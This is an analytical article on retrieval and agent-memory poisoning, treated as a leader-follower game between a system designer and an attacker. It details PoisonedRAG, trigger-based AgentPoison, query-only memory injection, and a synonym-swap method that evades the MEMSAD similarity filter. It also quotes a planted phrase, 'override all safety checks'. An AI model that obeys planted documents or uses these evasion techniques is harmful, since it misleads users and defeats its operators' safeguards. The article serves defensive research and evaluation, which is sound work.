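# Retrieval poisoning defence as a Stackelberg game between system designer and attacker

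## Retrieval poisoning and leader-follower games

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search component fetches at that moment. Search engines that show AI-written summaries use it, as do many company chatbots and AI agents. RAG lets a system use information newer than the model's training data, and it lets an organisation add private records without retraining the model. It also makes retrieval poisoning possible, in which an attacker who can add documents to the collection plants some for the system to fetch in order to change the model's answers.

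Defence against retrieval poisoning can be modelled as a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game after Heinrich von Stackelberg, the economist who used one to analyse two firms choosing how much to produce. The designer is the leader and commits to a policy for filtering, inspecting, ranking or combining documents. The attacker is the follower and writes documents in response, and may know a good deal about how the system will treat them. Few papers on retrieval poisoning state the problem explicitly in this form, so most of the relevant theory comes from general game theory and related security problems.

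### From a question to an answer

A RAG system has a corpus (the collection of documents), a retriever that searches it, and a language model that writes the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the best-known attack on such systems, describes the process in two steps.

The retrieval step begins with embeddings. An encoder turns each document into a long list of numbers, and its training places texts with related meanings close together. When a question $Q$ arrives, an encoder turns it into a list of the same kind. The retriever then gives every document $T_i$ a similarity score,

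$$S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i)\big),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and documents, and Sim is a standard measure of closeness such as the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The retriever keeps the $k$ documents with the highest scores, the "top-$k$". In the generation step, the system places those documents in the model's prompt together with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. Many commercial systems add a reranker in between, a slower and more accurate model that reads the question and each candidate document together and makes the final selection from a longer list.

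To get through both steps, a planted document must meet what Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The retrieval condition is that the document scores high enough to enter the top-$k$ for the attacker's target question. The generation condition is that its content leads the model to the attacker's answer once the model reads it. These conditions can conflict. A text that merely repeats the question would score very well but contain no claim, while a persuasive text on a slightly different subject might never be retrieved.

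For a single planted document, the chance of success is therefore a product:

$$\Pr(\text{answer changes})=\Pr(\text{retrieved})\times\Pr(\text{answer changes}\mid\text{retrieved}).$$

If the retriever selects a poisoned document 95% of the time and the document sways the model in 40% of those cases, the attacker gets the intended answer 38% of the time. A study could accurately report either 95% or 38% as the "attack success rate", though the two figures describe very different dangers. Defences such as filters and ranking rules lower the chance of retrieval, while careful ways of combining documents lower the chance that a retrieved document decides the answer.

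The retrieval condition also explains why a large corpus offers little protection. To enter the top five, a planted document needs to outscore all but four of the other documents. Only genuine documents close to the question make this harder, so adding a million documents on unrelated subjects does not help.

### Attacks from 2024 to late 2026

Zou and colleagues tested their attack on eight language models and three standard sets of questions. With five planted texts per targeted question, in a corpus of millions, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. On Natural Questions, a widely used set of real search queries, the rate was 97%, with 2,681,468 genuine texts in the corpus. The attacker in these tests could not read the corpus or query the language model, and in the 97% result had no access to the retriever either.

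Planting five texts is not hard when the corpus comes from the open web or Wikipedia. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that a malicious editor could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and they add that an insider could alter a company's private records. They also tested existing defences, including rewording the question and looking for statistically unusual text, and found them insufficient.

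Later attackers need fewer documents. In their survey *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that one coherent planted document can be enough to change an answer. They also report that planted texts have become more fluent and harder to tell from their surroundings, which makes defences that look for odd text less effective. The survey also covers attacks on agents' stored memories, image collections and code documentation, as well as attacks that make a system refuse to answer at all. Xu and colleagues note that most of this work assumes the attacker knows the exact question in advance. They think a more realistic attacker would try to push a claim such as "product X is worth buying" across many questions that the attacker cannot foresee. Few researchers have built such attacks, and almost nobody has tested a defence against them.

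Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how planted documents crowd out genuine ones in *ShieldRAG*, which proposes a defence. When five documents were retrieved ($k=5$), the planted share rose roughly in proportion to the number planted, for each of three attack methods. Many of the planted texts were also close in meaning to the genuine ones, so a filter that relies on similarity alone cannot separate them reliably. Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the final answer supports the attacker's claim but not the correct one. This test is stricter than checking whether the attacker's answer appears, so their success rates are hard to compare with older ones.

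*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested known attacks against a small language model on Natural Questions, with and without a reranker that its developers had trained only on harmless text. These attacks had been written for systems without a reranker. Judged by the model's final answers, the version of the PoisonedRAG attack that needs no access to the retriever succeeded on 72.6% of questions without the reranker and 34.8% with it. One of the newer single-document attacks fell from 85.8% to 3.0%. The reranker also raised the system's accuracy on clean data from 33.4% to 37.4%. Yang and colleagues then designed an attack with the same reranker in mind, and it was effective even with a single planted document.

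Documented cases outside the laboratory are cruder. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reported FBI allegations that an Oregon man posed on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, and with an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. Some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up. According to the court documents, his false posts meant that "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated" that he played for the team. He also allegedly posted screenshots of a Google AI Overview, the summary that Google prints above its search results, to support his story. Broderick (2026), in *Man posing as San Francisco 49ers player charged with defrauding dozens*, reported that the two men face charges of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit it. WSB-TV's *Man posing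 as NFL player may have dozens more catfishing victims* (2026) added that the authorities had identified 35 more potential victims. WSB-TV also described the men as using AI to manipulate Google's results. This is a stronger claim than the quoted court wording, which describes search tools picking up false posts but does not establish that he wrote them for that purpose.

In a deliberate test, researchers also made up a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four of the tools cited it within a week, as Southern (2026) reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no such effect, probably because a planted page on a well-covered subject has to outrank many genuine ones to reach the top-$k$. Nobody else had written about the made-up concept, and there were probably few genuine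 pages about the invented football career in the other case. Neither case shows much about what a skilled attacker could do to a well-defended system, but both show that deployed assistants repeat planted claims and that it can take very little effort to make them do so.

### Writing the problem as a game

Let $a$ stand for one concrete way of running the defence, for example "apply this filter at this setting". A policy $x$ assigns a probability $x_a$ to each such option. If it puts all the probability on one option, the policy is deterministic; otherwise it is what game theorists call a mixed strategy. The attacker chooses a set of documents $P$, containing at most $b$ documents, where $b$ is the poison budget. Let $\ell(a,P)$ be the harm to the designer when option $a$ meets the documents $P$, for instance the share of targeted questions that the system answers as the attacker wishes.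 The designer's problem is then

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{|P|\le b}\;L(x,P),\qquad\text{where}\quad L(x,P)=\sum_a x_a\,\ell(a,P).$$

The inner maximization over $P$ gives the attacker's best response, which is the most harmful set of documents given the policy. The outer part is the designer's choice of the policy with the least harmful worst case. An optimal policy and the attacker's best response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. This version assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the designer loses. If the attacker has other concerns, such as the penalty for getting caught, the attacker maximizes a separate payoff and the designer bears the resulting harm.

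The formula assumes that the attacker knows $x$, including the probabilities, but not which option the system will draw. Security engineers have long made a similar assumption, following Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Zou and colleagues invoke this principle to justify testing against an attacker who knows the retriever's parameters. The assumption is cautious and often realistic, since many systems use retrievers that anyone can download.

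Zou and colleagues formulated the attacker's side of this game as an optimization problem, in which the attacker chooses the planted texts that maximize the share of targeted questions on which the model gives the attacker's answer. This is the inner maximum, with the defence held fixed. The space of possible documents is far too large to search for an exact solution, so they used heuristics based on the retrieval and generation conditions.

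The substitution matters a good deal for reading robustness figures. For any particular attack $P_{\text{test}}$ within the budget,

$$L(x,P_{\text{test}})\;\le\;\max_{|P|\le b}L(x,P).$$

Leaving aside sampling error, a measured success rate is a lower bound on the harm that the best attacker could do. If a defence paper reports that an attack now succeeds 3% of the time, the worst case is at least 3%. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest how far the worst case can exceed a measured rate. Against the system without a reranker, the version of the PoisonedRAG attack that uses the retriever's parameters succeeded on 44.2% of questions, while the version that doesn't use them succeeded on 72.6%. An attacker who responds optimally can't do worse with extra knowledge, since the attacker can always ignore it, so the better-informed attack was some way from a best response.

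### Two detectors and a coin

A small invented example shows how randomness can help the defender. Suppose planted documents come in two writing styles, A and B. Detector A catches every planted document in style A and misses those in style B, and detector B does the reverse. Running a detector takes a lot of compute, so the system can run only one per document. The attacker plants one document, which changes the answer if it gets past the detector. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

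| | Attacker writes in style A | Attacker writes in style B |
|---|---|---|
| System runs detector A | 0 | 1 |
| System runs detector B | 1 | 0 |

Any fixed choice of detector fails against an attacker who knows it. If the designer always runs detector A, the attacker writes in style B and succeeds every time.

Now suppose the system runs detector A with probability $p$ and detector B otherwise, choosing only after the attacker has written the document. A text in style A gets through with probability $1-p$, and one in style B with probability $p$. The attacker picks the style more likely to get through, so the designer faces a loss of $\max(p,1-p)$. This is smallest at $p=\tfrac12$, where it equals one half. Choosing between the detectors with equal probability therefore halves the attacker's success without improving either detector, even if the attacker knows $p$.

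The gain disappears if the attacker can see how the coin lands before writing the document. The attacker then uses style B after heads and style A after tails, and the document always gets through. Conitzer (2016) shows more generally in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that committing to a probability distribution differs from randomly choosing a fixed action to commit to. In the second case, the follower sees the chosen action and responds to it, so the leader can do no better than committing to the best fixed action.

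A designer who draws a detector at random only once, on launch day, can accidentally reveal the choice. An attacker who can submit trial documents will soon find out which detector is running, and the defence is then as weak as a fixed choice. Drawing again for each question avoids this, but a document that stays in the corpus gets many chances to evade detection and corrupts about half of the answers. If the system also deletes a document permanently the first time a detector catches it, the chance that the document survives ten draws is below one in a thousand.

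The result also depends on the poison budget. Suppose the attacker plants $n$ documents, one survivor is enough to change the answer, and the system flips a separate coin for each document. The attacker then succeeds with probability $1-(\tfrac12)^n$, which is three quarters for two documents and 31 in 32 for five. With one shared coin for the whole batch, the attacker can guarantee success by planting one document in each style, since one of them will get through. If at least three of five planted documents must survive to change the answer, separate coins bring the attacker's probability of success back to one half. Randomizing the inspection therefore helps much more when a single document cannot decide the answer, but recent single-document attacks target systems where it can.

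### What moving first is worth

In the detector example, the designer only limits the damage. In other games, a leader can gain outright by committing, because the commitment changes what the follower wants to do. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed this with a small abstract game in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006). The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's, and higher is better.

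| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays Up, which gives the leader one more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so the leader gets 2.

If the leader can commit to Down and the follower sees this, the follower prefers Right, which gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0, and the leader gets 3. Committing to an action that looked inferior raises the leader's payoff because it gives the follower a reason to choose the column the leader prefers.

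The leader can do better still by mixing, playing Down with probability $p$. The follower then expects $1-p$ from Left and $p$ from Right, so it is willing to play Right once $p$ reaches one half. If the follower plays Right, the leader expects $4(1-p)+3p=4-p$, which falls as $p$ rises. The leader therefore chooses $p=1/2$, the smallest value that keeps the follower on Right, and expects 3.5.

At exactly one half, however, the follower is indifferent, because Left and Right both give it 0.5. If it chooses Left, the leader gets 1.5 instead of 3.5. The usual convention is that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. In theory this assumption matters very little, even when the follower is an attacker, because the leader can make the follower strictly prefer Right. Playing Down with probability 0.51 gives the follower 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, and the leader still gets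 3.49. By moving closer to one half, the leader can get as close to 3.5 as desired. In practice, a designer has only estimates of the attacker's payoffs, and a policy set exactly at the point of indifference can fail badly if an estimate is slightly off.

### Zero-sum games, where moving first gains nothing

The detector example is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever the attacker gains, the designer loses. In such games, committing to a mixed strategy gives the leader no advantage over simultaneous play. If the leader commits to a mixed strategy $x$, the follower maximizes its own payoff by minimizing the leader's. The leader therefore chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff, as a very cautious player would in simultaneous play.

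John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that the most a player can guarantee with a mixed strategy equals the least to which the opponent can hold that player. Conitzer explains that committing to a mixed strategy therefore leads the first player to the same strategies and the same value as simultaneous play. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026), a study of competing taxi firms, relies on the same result. In the detector example, the value is one half whether or not the designer announces the coin. Tie-breaking does not matter either, because replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the designer.

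The equivalence depends on randomization. A designer who must commit to a fixed detector loses every time, while one who picks the detector by a hidden coin flip loses half the time. In a zero-sum game the designer therefore need not worry about the attacker learning the probabilities, but should hide the individual draws.

Zero-sum games are also easier to compute. A single linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently, finds the best policy:

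$$\text{minimize } v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x_a\,\ell(a,P)\le v\ \text{ for every } P,\qquad \sum_a x_a=1,\quad x_a\ge 0.$$

Here $v$ is the designer's worst-case loss, and each possible attack adds one constraint. When the players' interests are not directly opposed, Conitzer's method solves one linear program for each possible reply by the follower and keeps the best result. Either calculation is quick for two detectors and two writing styles, but real documents would need a constraint for every possible text within the budget, which is too many to list. Anyone applying the theory to retrieval must therefore restrict the attacker's options to a manageable set, and the resulting guarantee covers only that set.

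Whether retrieval poisoning is zero-sum depends on which losses are included in the payoffs. Suppose the designer also incurs losses from running detectors and wrongly rejecting genuine documents, and these losses do not depend on what the attacker plants. They then do not affect the attacker's best choice of documents, and committing to a mixed strategy still has the same value for the designer as simultaneous play. The two values can differ if the attacker also has something to lose.

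In another invented example, the designer loses 1 and the attacker gains 1 if a planted document goes undetected. Inspecting loses the designer 0.2 and always finds a planted document, in which case the attacker loses 1, perhaps in the form of a long-established account. If both sides choose at once, the only equilibrium has the designer inspecting half the time and the attacker planting a fifth of the time, and the designer loses 0.2 on average. If the designer can commit to inspecting just over half the time, the attacker would expect to lose by planting and so stays away. The designer then loses only a little more than 0.1 on average, all from inspections.

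That result has two limits. When there are no attacks, the designer would save money by quietly dropping the inspections, and an attacker who expects this will not be deterred. The policy therefore has to be hard to reverse, or at least visible enough for an attacker to notice a change. The saving also shrinks as the attacker's penalty falls. If getting caught carries no penalty, as with a throwaway account on the open web, only constant inspection deters attacks, and the designer is back to losing 0.2. Commitment helps more when a company is guarding its own records against employees, who can lose their jobs.

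## An agent's memory guarded by a similarity threshold

AI agents often keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or the results of past tasks. Before each new task, the agent retrieves the most relevant notes, so its memory is a small corpus, and one false note can affect many later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates where a user wants copies of invoices sent. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent that stores the false preference keeps leaking them. All five open-source memory systems tested in the paper were susceptible to this kind of poisoning.

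MEMSAD, a defence published in May 2026, is one of the few whose author explicitly defines memory poisoning as a Stackelberg game. The designer commits to a filter that checks each new entry before the agent stores it. The filter compares the entry with users' past questions and rejects it if the match is suspiciously close.

### Three attacks that need different access

The MEMSAD paper tests its defence against three published attacks. Of these, *InjecMEM* (2026) requires the least access. The attacker interacts with the agent only once, cannot read or edit its memory, and tries to plant an entry that the agent will retrieve for later questions on a chosen topic.

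*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduces MINJA, an attack that also needs no direct access to the memory. The attacker sends a series of queries, and the agent itself writes the harmful records while answering them. It later retrieves those records for other users.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker with much more access, who can write directly into the memory and inspect the encoder that produces the embeddings. The attacker also chooses a trigger, a short piece of text that makes the agent retrieve the planted entries whenever it appears in a question. Questions without the trigger get normal answers, so the attack is hard to notice. Chen and colleagues reported that, with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned, 82% of triggered questions retrieved a planted entry and 63% produced the result the attacker intended.

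### The players' payoffs

The designer chooses $\kappa$ (kappa), which sets how lenient the filter is, and the attacker chooses a set of entries $P$. Let $r(\kappa,P)$ be the share of targeted questions that retrieve a planted entry after filtering, and let $F(\kappa)$ be the false positive rate, the share of genuine entries that the filter rejects. In simplified form, the payoffs are

$$U_{\text{attacker}}=c\,r(\kappa,P),\qquad U_{\text{designer}}=-c\,r(\kappa,P)-\lambda F(\kappa),$$

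where $\lambda$ is the weight that the designer gives to false alarms and $c$ is the probability that a retrieved entry has its intended effect. Treating $c$ as a constant is the payload-invariance assumption: rewording an entry to get it past the filter does not make it any less effective once the agent reads it.

These payoffs do not sum to zero, because the designer also loses $\lambda F(\kappa)$. But like the inspection costs discussed earlier, that loss does not depend on what the attacker plants, so the game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game.

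MEMSAD's game excludes mixed strategies. The designer must pick one threshold from a fixed range, and the attacker knows which one, much like the designer in the coin example who always runs the same detector.

The tests do not establish the payload-invariance assumption. MEMSAD projects how often each attack would finally succeed by multiplying its retrieval rate by a constant from the original attack paper. This gave 68% for AgentPoison, but the measured rate with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was 20% for text answers and 48% when the agent could use tools such as email. The constant clearly varies between agents. The game only needs it to stay the same across different wordings of an entry, which MEMSAD did not measure.

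### How the filter scores an entry

The filter keeps a history $H$ of recent user questions. For each new entry $m$ it computes the similarity to every question in the history, then averages the highest similarity and the mean similarity:

$$s(m;H)=\tfrac12\max_{q\in H}\cos\big(E(m),E(q)\big)+\tfrac12\,\underset{q\in H}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\cos\big(E(m),E(q)\big),$$

where $E$ is the encoder. The designer also scores a sample of genuine entries, 50 in the main tests, and finds their mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$. The filter rejects a new entry if

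$$s(m;H)>\hat\mu+\kappa\hat\sigma.$$

The main tests use $\kappa=2$, so the filter rejects an entry only if its score reaches two standard deviations above the average for genuine entries. The check takes about a millisecond.

The reasoning is that a planted entry has to resemble the questions it targets, or the agent will never retrieve it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about users' preferences and then started new conversations with six models. The memory system retrieved the false memory for 90–95% of related questions but only 3–8% of unrelated ones. They also showed how an attacker could reword a memory to bring it closer to likely future questions. This rewording should raise the memory's MEMSAD score, provided that the history already contains similar questions.

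### Gradient coupling

MEMSAD's central theoretical result, the gradient coupling theorem, concerns an attacker who adjusts an entry to lower its score. Let $e$ be the entry's embedding, scaled to length one, and let $q^*$ be the question that the attacker is targeting. The retriever ranks the entry by $R(e)=\cos(e,E(q^*))$. Suppose the filter's score is an increasing function of the same similarity, $D(e)=g(R(e))$. By the chain rule,

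$$\nabla D(e)=g'(R(e))\,\nabla R(e),\qquad g'>0.$$

The gradients of the detection score and the retrieval similarity point in the same direction, so any small change an attacker makes to the embedding to lower the detection score also lowers the similarity that gets the entry retrieved.

The theorem depends on the filter and the retriever measuring similarity to the same question. This holds if the target question is in the history and is the past question closest to the entry. If another past question is closer, the attacker can move the entry away from that one without moving it away from the target. The mean similarity in MEMSAD's score is another complication, because moving the entry away from the nearest question could bring it closer to the others. The theorem therefore assumes that this opposing effect is limited, and it stayed well within the required limit for all six encoders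 tested.

Even when the theorem holds exactly, an attacker may be able to lower an entry's similarity and still have it retrieved, because retrieval depends on rank. Suppose the agent retrieves five entries, and the fifth-best genuine one has similarity 0.50 to the target question. Suppose also that the filter checks only similarity to this question and rejects anything above 0.60. An attacker whose entry scores 0.70 can lower the score to 0.59. The entry has lost 0.11 of similarity, as the theorem requires, but it passes the filter and the agent still retrieves it.

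Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would not close this gap if the filter screens every entry, because it would also reject the genuine entries that score above 0.50. A planted entry scoring just under 0.50 would then outrank nearly all the genuine entries that remain. In this idealized version, an attacker who can reach any desired similarity succeeds at every threshold by aiming just below it. The designer can prevent this only if enough highly relevant genuine entries bypass the filter, perhaps because the agent stored them before the filter was installed.

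### What the certificate covers

MEMSAD also comes with a certificate, a condition under which the filter is guaranteed to detect an entry. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the planted entry's similarity to the target question exceeds that of the most similar genuine entry in the reference sample. The filter detects the planted entry if

$$\Delta>\kappa\hat\sigma+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ allows for error in estimating the threshold from a limited sample.

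The proof assumes that the target question is in the history, so the planted entry's highest similarity to any past question is at least its similarity to the target. It also assumes that the entry's average similarity to past questions is not unusually low, and that the best genuine entry scores roughly at or above the threshold. Under these assumptions, the planted entry's score exceeds the threshold whenever $\Delta$ is large enough.

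The end of the proof has a gap. With equal weights on the highest and mean similarity, the steps of the proof give the condition $\Delta>\eta_{\text{mean}}+4\eta$, where $\eta_{\text{mean}}$ is an allowance for how far the entry's mean similarity falls below that of the best genuine entry. The simpler condition above replaces this one, but it is valid only if $\eta_{\text{mean}}+3\eta\le\kappa\hat\sigma$, which the proof does not show. That inequality could easily fail for an entry that closely matches one question and is unrelated to the rest.

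The more practical limit is that the certificate only covers planted entries that beat the *best* genuine entry by a margin. An attacker trying to enter the top five only has to beat the fifth-best. The certificate therefore rules out careless attacks that make an entry far more relevant than necessary, but an attacker playing a best response would usually avoid doing that.

Another of MEMSAD's theorems describes it as "minimax optimal", but the theorem compares how many genuine entries different threshold filters need for calibration, which has little to do with the Stackelberg game. It assumes that genuine and planted entries have normally distributed scores that the attacker does not change. Because the two distributions overlap, a threshold filter makes some errors however much data it has. The paper's estimates of that overlap imply that even a perfectly placed threshold would misclassify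 about 17% of entries for MINJA and 26% for InjecMEM, if planted and genuine entries were equally common.

### Results of the main tests

The main experiment used a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries, including calendar events, user preferences and factual notes. The author tested each attack with 100 targeted questions, each of which retrieved five entries, and repeated the tests with five random seeds. Besides MEMSAD, the author tested several other filters and a composite. A watermark filter accepts only entries with a hidden statistical pattern that the designer adds to legitimate text. A probe filter compares each entry with 16 fixed questions on sensitive subjects. The table shows retrieval rates without a defence and the share of planted entries that each filter detected.

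| | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted entries | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted questions retrieving a planted entry | 100% | 14% | 7% |
| Detected by MEMSAD, ordinary calibration | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Detected by probe filter | 100% | 7% | 60% |
| Detected by watermark filter | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detected by composite | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AgentPoison reaches a 100% retrieval rate only when tested as Chen and colleagues specified, with the trigger in the question. MEMSAD notes that earlier evaluations left the trigger out and found a rate of only 25%.

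The trigger is also why MEMSAD missed every AgentPoison entry. Chen and colleagues choose triggers that place triggered questions far from ordinary ones in the embedding space. The planted entries contain the trigger too, so they are not very similar to any question in an ordinary history. When the author calibrated the filter with triggered questions instead, it detected all of them. But the filter checks entries as they are written, and an attacker would normally plant them before anyone asks a triggered question. The designer would therefore have to know the trigger in advance to get the same result against a new attack.

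The other detection rates are very uncertain because there were few planted entries. MEMSAD caught four of MINJA's ten planted entries, which is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74% if the entries count as independent trials. In other tests in the appendices, with different planted entries and calibration, it caught 80% or 100%.

MINJA and InjecMEM may also be more dangerous than their low retrieval rates suggest. If each question independently has a 14% chance of retrieving a planted entry, there is a 95% chance that at least one of twenty will. The rates also depend heavily on what else is in the memory. MINJA's rate was 60% with 500 entries, and 58% in a memory of 1,000 that included factual passages from Natural Questions. However, retrieving a planted entry does not guarantee harm, since GPT-4o-mini did not carry out the attacker's instructions in any of the MINJA or InjecMEM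 tests.

A memory system can also disrupt an attack by accident. The widely used Mem0 has a language model rewrite entries before storing them. In the author's tests, this reduced AgentPoison's retrieval rate from 100% to zero, presumably because the rewriting removed the trigger. Relying on this would be risky, because Yang and colleagues found Mem0 and four other systems susceptible in MemoryDojo, where the planted text was an ordinary instruction. They also found that adapting the text to each memory system increased success by roughly 2% to 31%.

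The planted entries in the MEMSAD tests were easy to recognize from their text. Many contained phrases such as "override all safety checks". When asked whether each entry was malicious, GPT-4o-mini detected all the planted ones with no false alarms, though it took over a second per entry. Other tests have been much harder for this kind of defence. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that none of four existing defences against malicious instructions, including one that used a language model with 70 billion parameters, combined a high detection rate with few false alarms.

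Checking entries one at a time can also miss attacks that are split across several harmless-looking entries or that use an entry that only matters in a particular situation. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) included both kinds in its 1,227 test cases. Without a defence, the poisoned memory produced the attacker's result in 62.6% of cases, averaged over ten models. A filter for unusual entries reduced this to 43.4%, and one that checked new entries for consistency reduced it to 20.1%. With the consistency check, the success rate was 4.8% for single, openly harmful entries, 22.5% for split attacks and 27.8% for those that waited for a particular situation. Neither filter was MEMSAD, but MEMSAD also scores each entry separately. *A-MemGuard* makes the same criticism and instead compares entries with one another after retrieval. A designer could therefore combine it with MEMSAD, though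 the MEMSAD paper did not test the combination.

### Changing words without moving the embedding

The gradient coupling theorem assumes the attacker can adjust an embedding smoothly. But the attacker changes words, and many encoders give almost the same embedding to a sentence and its paraphrase. If replacing one word with a synonym moves the embedding by at most $\varepsilon$, then $n$ replacements change both the entry's similarity to the target question and its MEMSAD score by at most $n\varepsilon$. The entry stays relevant, and a small drop in score may bring it below the threshold.

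To test this, the author simulated an attacker who knows the filter's mean, standard deviation and $\kappa$. The attacker replaced words with synonyms to lower the score as far as possible while keeping each entry in the top five. This took an average of 3.8 to 5.1 replacements per entry. All the AgentPoison and InjecMEM entries and 80% of the MINJA entries then evaded MEMSAD, with no loss of retrieval.

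Finding the smallest set of word changes that evades the filter is NP-hard for some encoders, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This difficulty gives little protection in practice, because the simulated attacker succeeded by picking one replacement at a time.

The author estimates $\varepsilon$ at about 0.004, so five synonym replacements can change the score by only about 0.02. Synonyms can therefore move an entry below the threshold only if its score was already close. MEMSAD with ordinary calibration missed every AgentPoison entry before any words were changed, so a 100% evasion rate for that attack may not reflect any effect of the synonyms.

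An appendix also gives very different results for what appears to be the same kind of attack. There, MEMSAD still detected 80% of MINJA entries after synonym replacement, down from 100%, and with triggered calibration it detected every AgentPoison entry. Only InjecMEM's entries all escaped detection, and MEMSAD had detected just 20% of them before the replacements. According to the main text, MINJA's entries still met the condition for certified detection after the replacements, with a margin of 0.13 where 0.08 was needed. If that were true of each entry and the certificate's assumptions held, none of them could have evaded the filter, yet 80% did. Perhaps 0.13 is an average, or one of the assumptions failed.

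Small changes in wording can move an entry across the similarity threshold without dropping it from the top five. This is consistent with the coupling theorem because the two scores can fall together by too little to affect the ranking. The exact share of attacks that can exploit this gap is unclear.

MEMSAD+, an extended version, also checks how often short sequences of letters occur in an entry. Replacing a word with a synonym changes the spelling, so it can change this measure even when the embedding hardly moves. Detection of InjecMEM rose from 20% to 60% for the original entries and from 0% to 40% after synonym replacement, while detection of the altered MINJA entries stayed at 80%. The attacker in this comparison chose synonyms to fool the embedding score. An attacker who knew about MEMSAD+ could also take spelling into account, but the author did not test this.

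### Where the composite's perfect score comes from

The composite filter rejects an entry if the watermark, MEMSAD or the probe filter does, according to an appendix. It detected every planted entry from all three attacks, with a reported false positive rate of zero. The watermark accounts for the perfect detection rate, since it caught every planted entry by itself.

This is a problem because the watermark may not work against MINJA in a real system. MINJA gets the agent to write the harmful entry, and an agent that watermarks whatever it stores would watermark that entry too. The author acknowledges this and attributes the composite's success against MINJA to MEMSAD instead. In the same results, however, MEMSAD detected only 40% of MINJA's entries and the probe filter 7%, so without the watermark the composite could have caught at most 47%.

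The zero false positive rate does not fit this definition either. The probe filter alone rejected 1% of genuine entries, and a composite that rejects whatever any component rejects must reject at least as many. The main text describes a different composite, which adds up weighted votes, but the appendix withdraws that description. Weighted voting would not explain the results either. If each component votes yes or no, the watermark needs support from another component to reject an entry, which again limits detection of MINJA to 47%.

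The author also did not test the composite against an adaptive attacker. The synonym attack was designed to lower MEMSAD's score, and the further tests in the appendices apply it only to MEMSAD and MEMSAD+. One appendix reports that a "composite" defence stopped poison from spreading among 20 simulated agents, but the defence in that simulation was MEMSAD with a stricter threshold.

Adapting an attack to a defence can make it much more effective. Pulipaka and colleagues tested instructions that tell an assistant not to store memories suggested by outside documents. On the model Kimi-K2.6, one optimized set of instructions held the share of false memories stored to 6.2%, but the share rose to 64.6% when they adapted the attack to those instructions. That defence works very differently from a watermark, so the figures do not predict how the composite would perform, but the result shows why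 three attacks designed without the composite in mind cannot establish its worst case.

### Looking for the equilibrium

MEMSAD proves that an equilibrium exists but does not calculate one. The proof has the designer choose a threshold from a fixed range to minimize the best attack's retrieval rate, and it omits the penalty for false alarms. The solution is then trivial because a stricter filter accepts fewer planted entries, so the designer should always choose the strictest threshold allowed.

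Restoring the penalty makes the choice of threshold meaningful but invalidates the proof. The proof relies on upper semicontinuity, which guarantees that a function reaches a maximum on a closed interval, but the designer needs a minimum. There may not be one, because the designer might want the threshold as close as possible below the score of a planted entry, and no value is closest. This matters little in practice, since the designer can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result.

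The published tests contain enough data for a rough calculation with only three possible attacks. The table below shows this calculation, based on the results for a memory of 200 entries with triggered calibration. The calculation assumes that removing part of an attack has the same effect as planting fewer entries, and it interpolates linearly between the tested numbers of entries.

| $\kappa$ | False positive rate | Retrieval rate of the best attack | Best attack |
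|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 10% | InjecMEM |
| 1.5 | 5% | 20% | InjecMEM |
| 2.0 | 0% | 30% | InjecMEM |
| 2.5 | 0% | 40% | InjecMEM |
| 3.0 | 0% | 80% | AgentPoison |

Moving from $\kappa=1$ to $\kappa=2$ avoids 10 percentage points of false positives but adds 20 points to the attacker's retrieval rate. The author's setting of 2 is the best choice only if a point of false positives is at least twice as harmful as a point of retrieval. Otherwise, $\kappa=1$ is better. With ordinary calibration, AgentPoison gets past the filter at every setting tested, so a stricter threshold only adds false positives.

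Randomizing would not help in this small game. InjecMEM is the best attack at both of the settings worth considering, so choosing between them by coin flip would give the average of the two results. Randomizing helped in the earlier example with two detectors because each detector had a different weakness.

Randomizing the threshold could help more against an attacker who writes new entries to evade the filter. If the threshold is always 0.60, an entry that scores 0.59 escapes detection. If the designer secretly draws 0.55 or 0.60 with equal probability for each entry, the attacker must either accept a 50% risk of detection or lower the score below 0.55, which may drop the entry out of the top five. MEMSAD's game excludes random thresholds, so an equilibrium within it would not show how well a designer could do by using one with the same similarity score.

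### Rejecting the most useful entries

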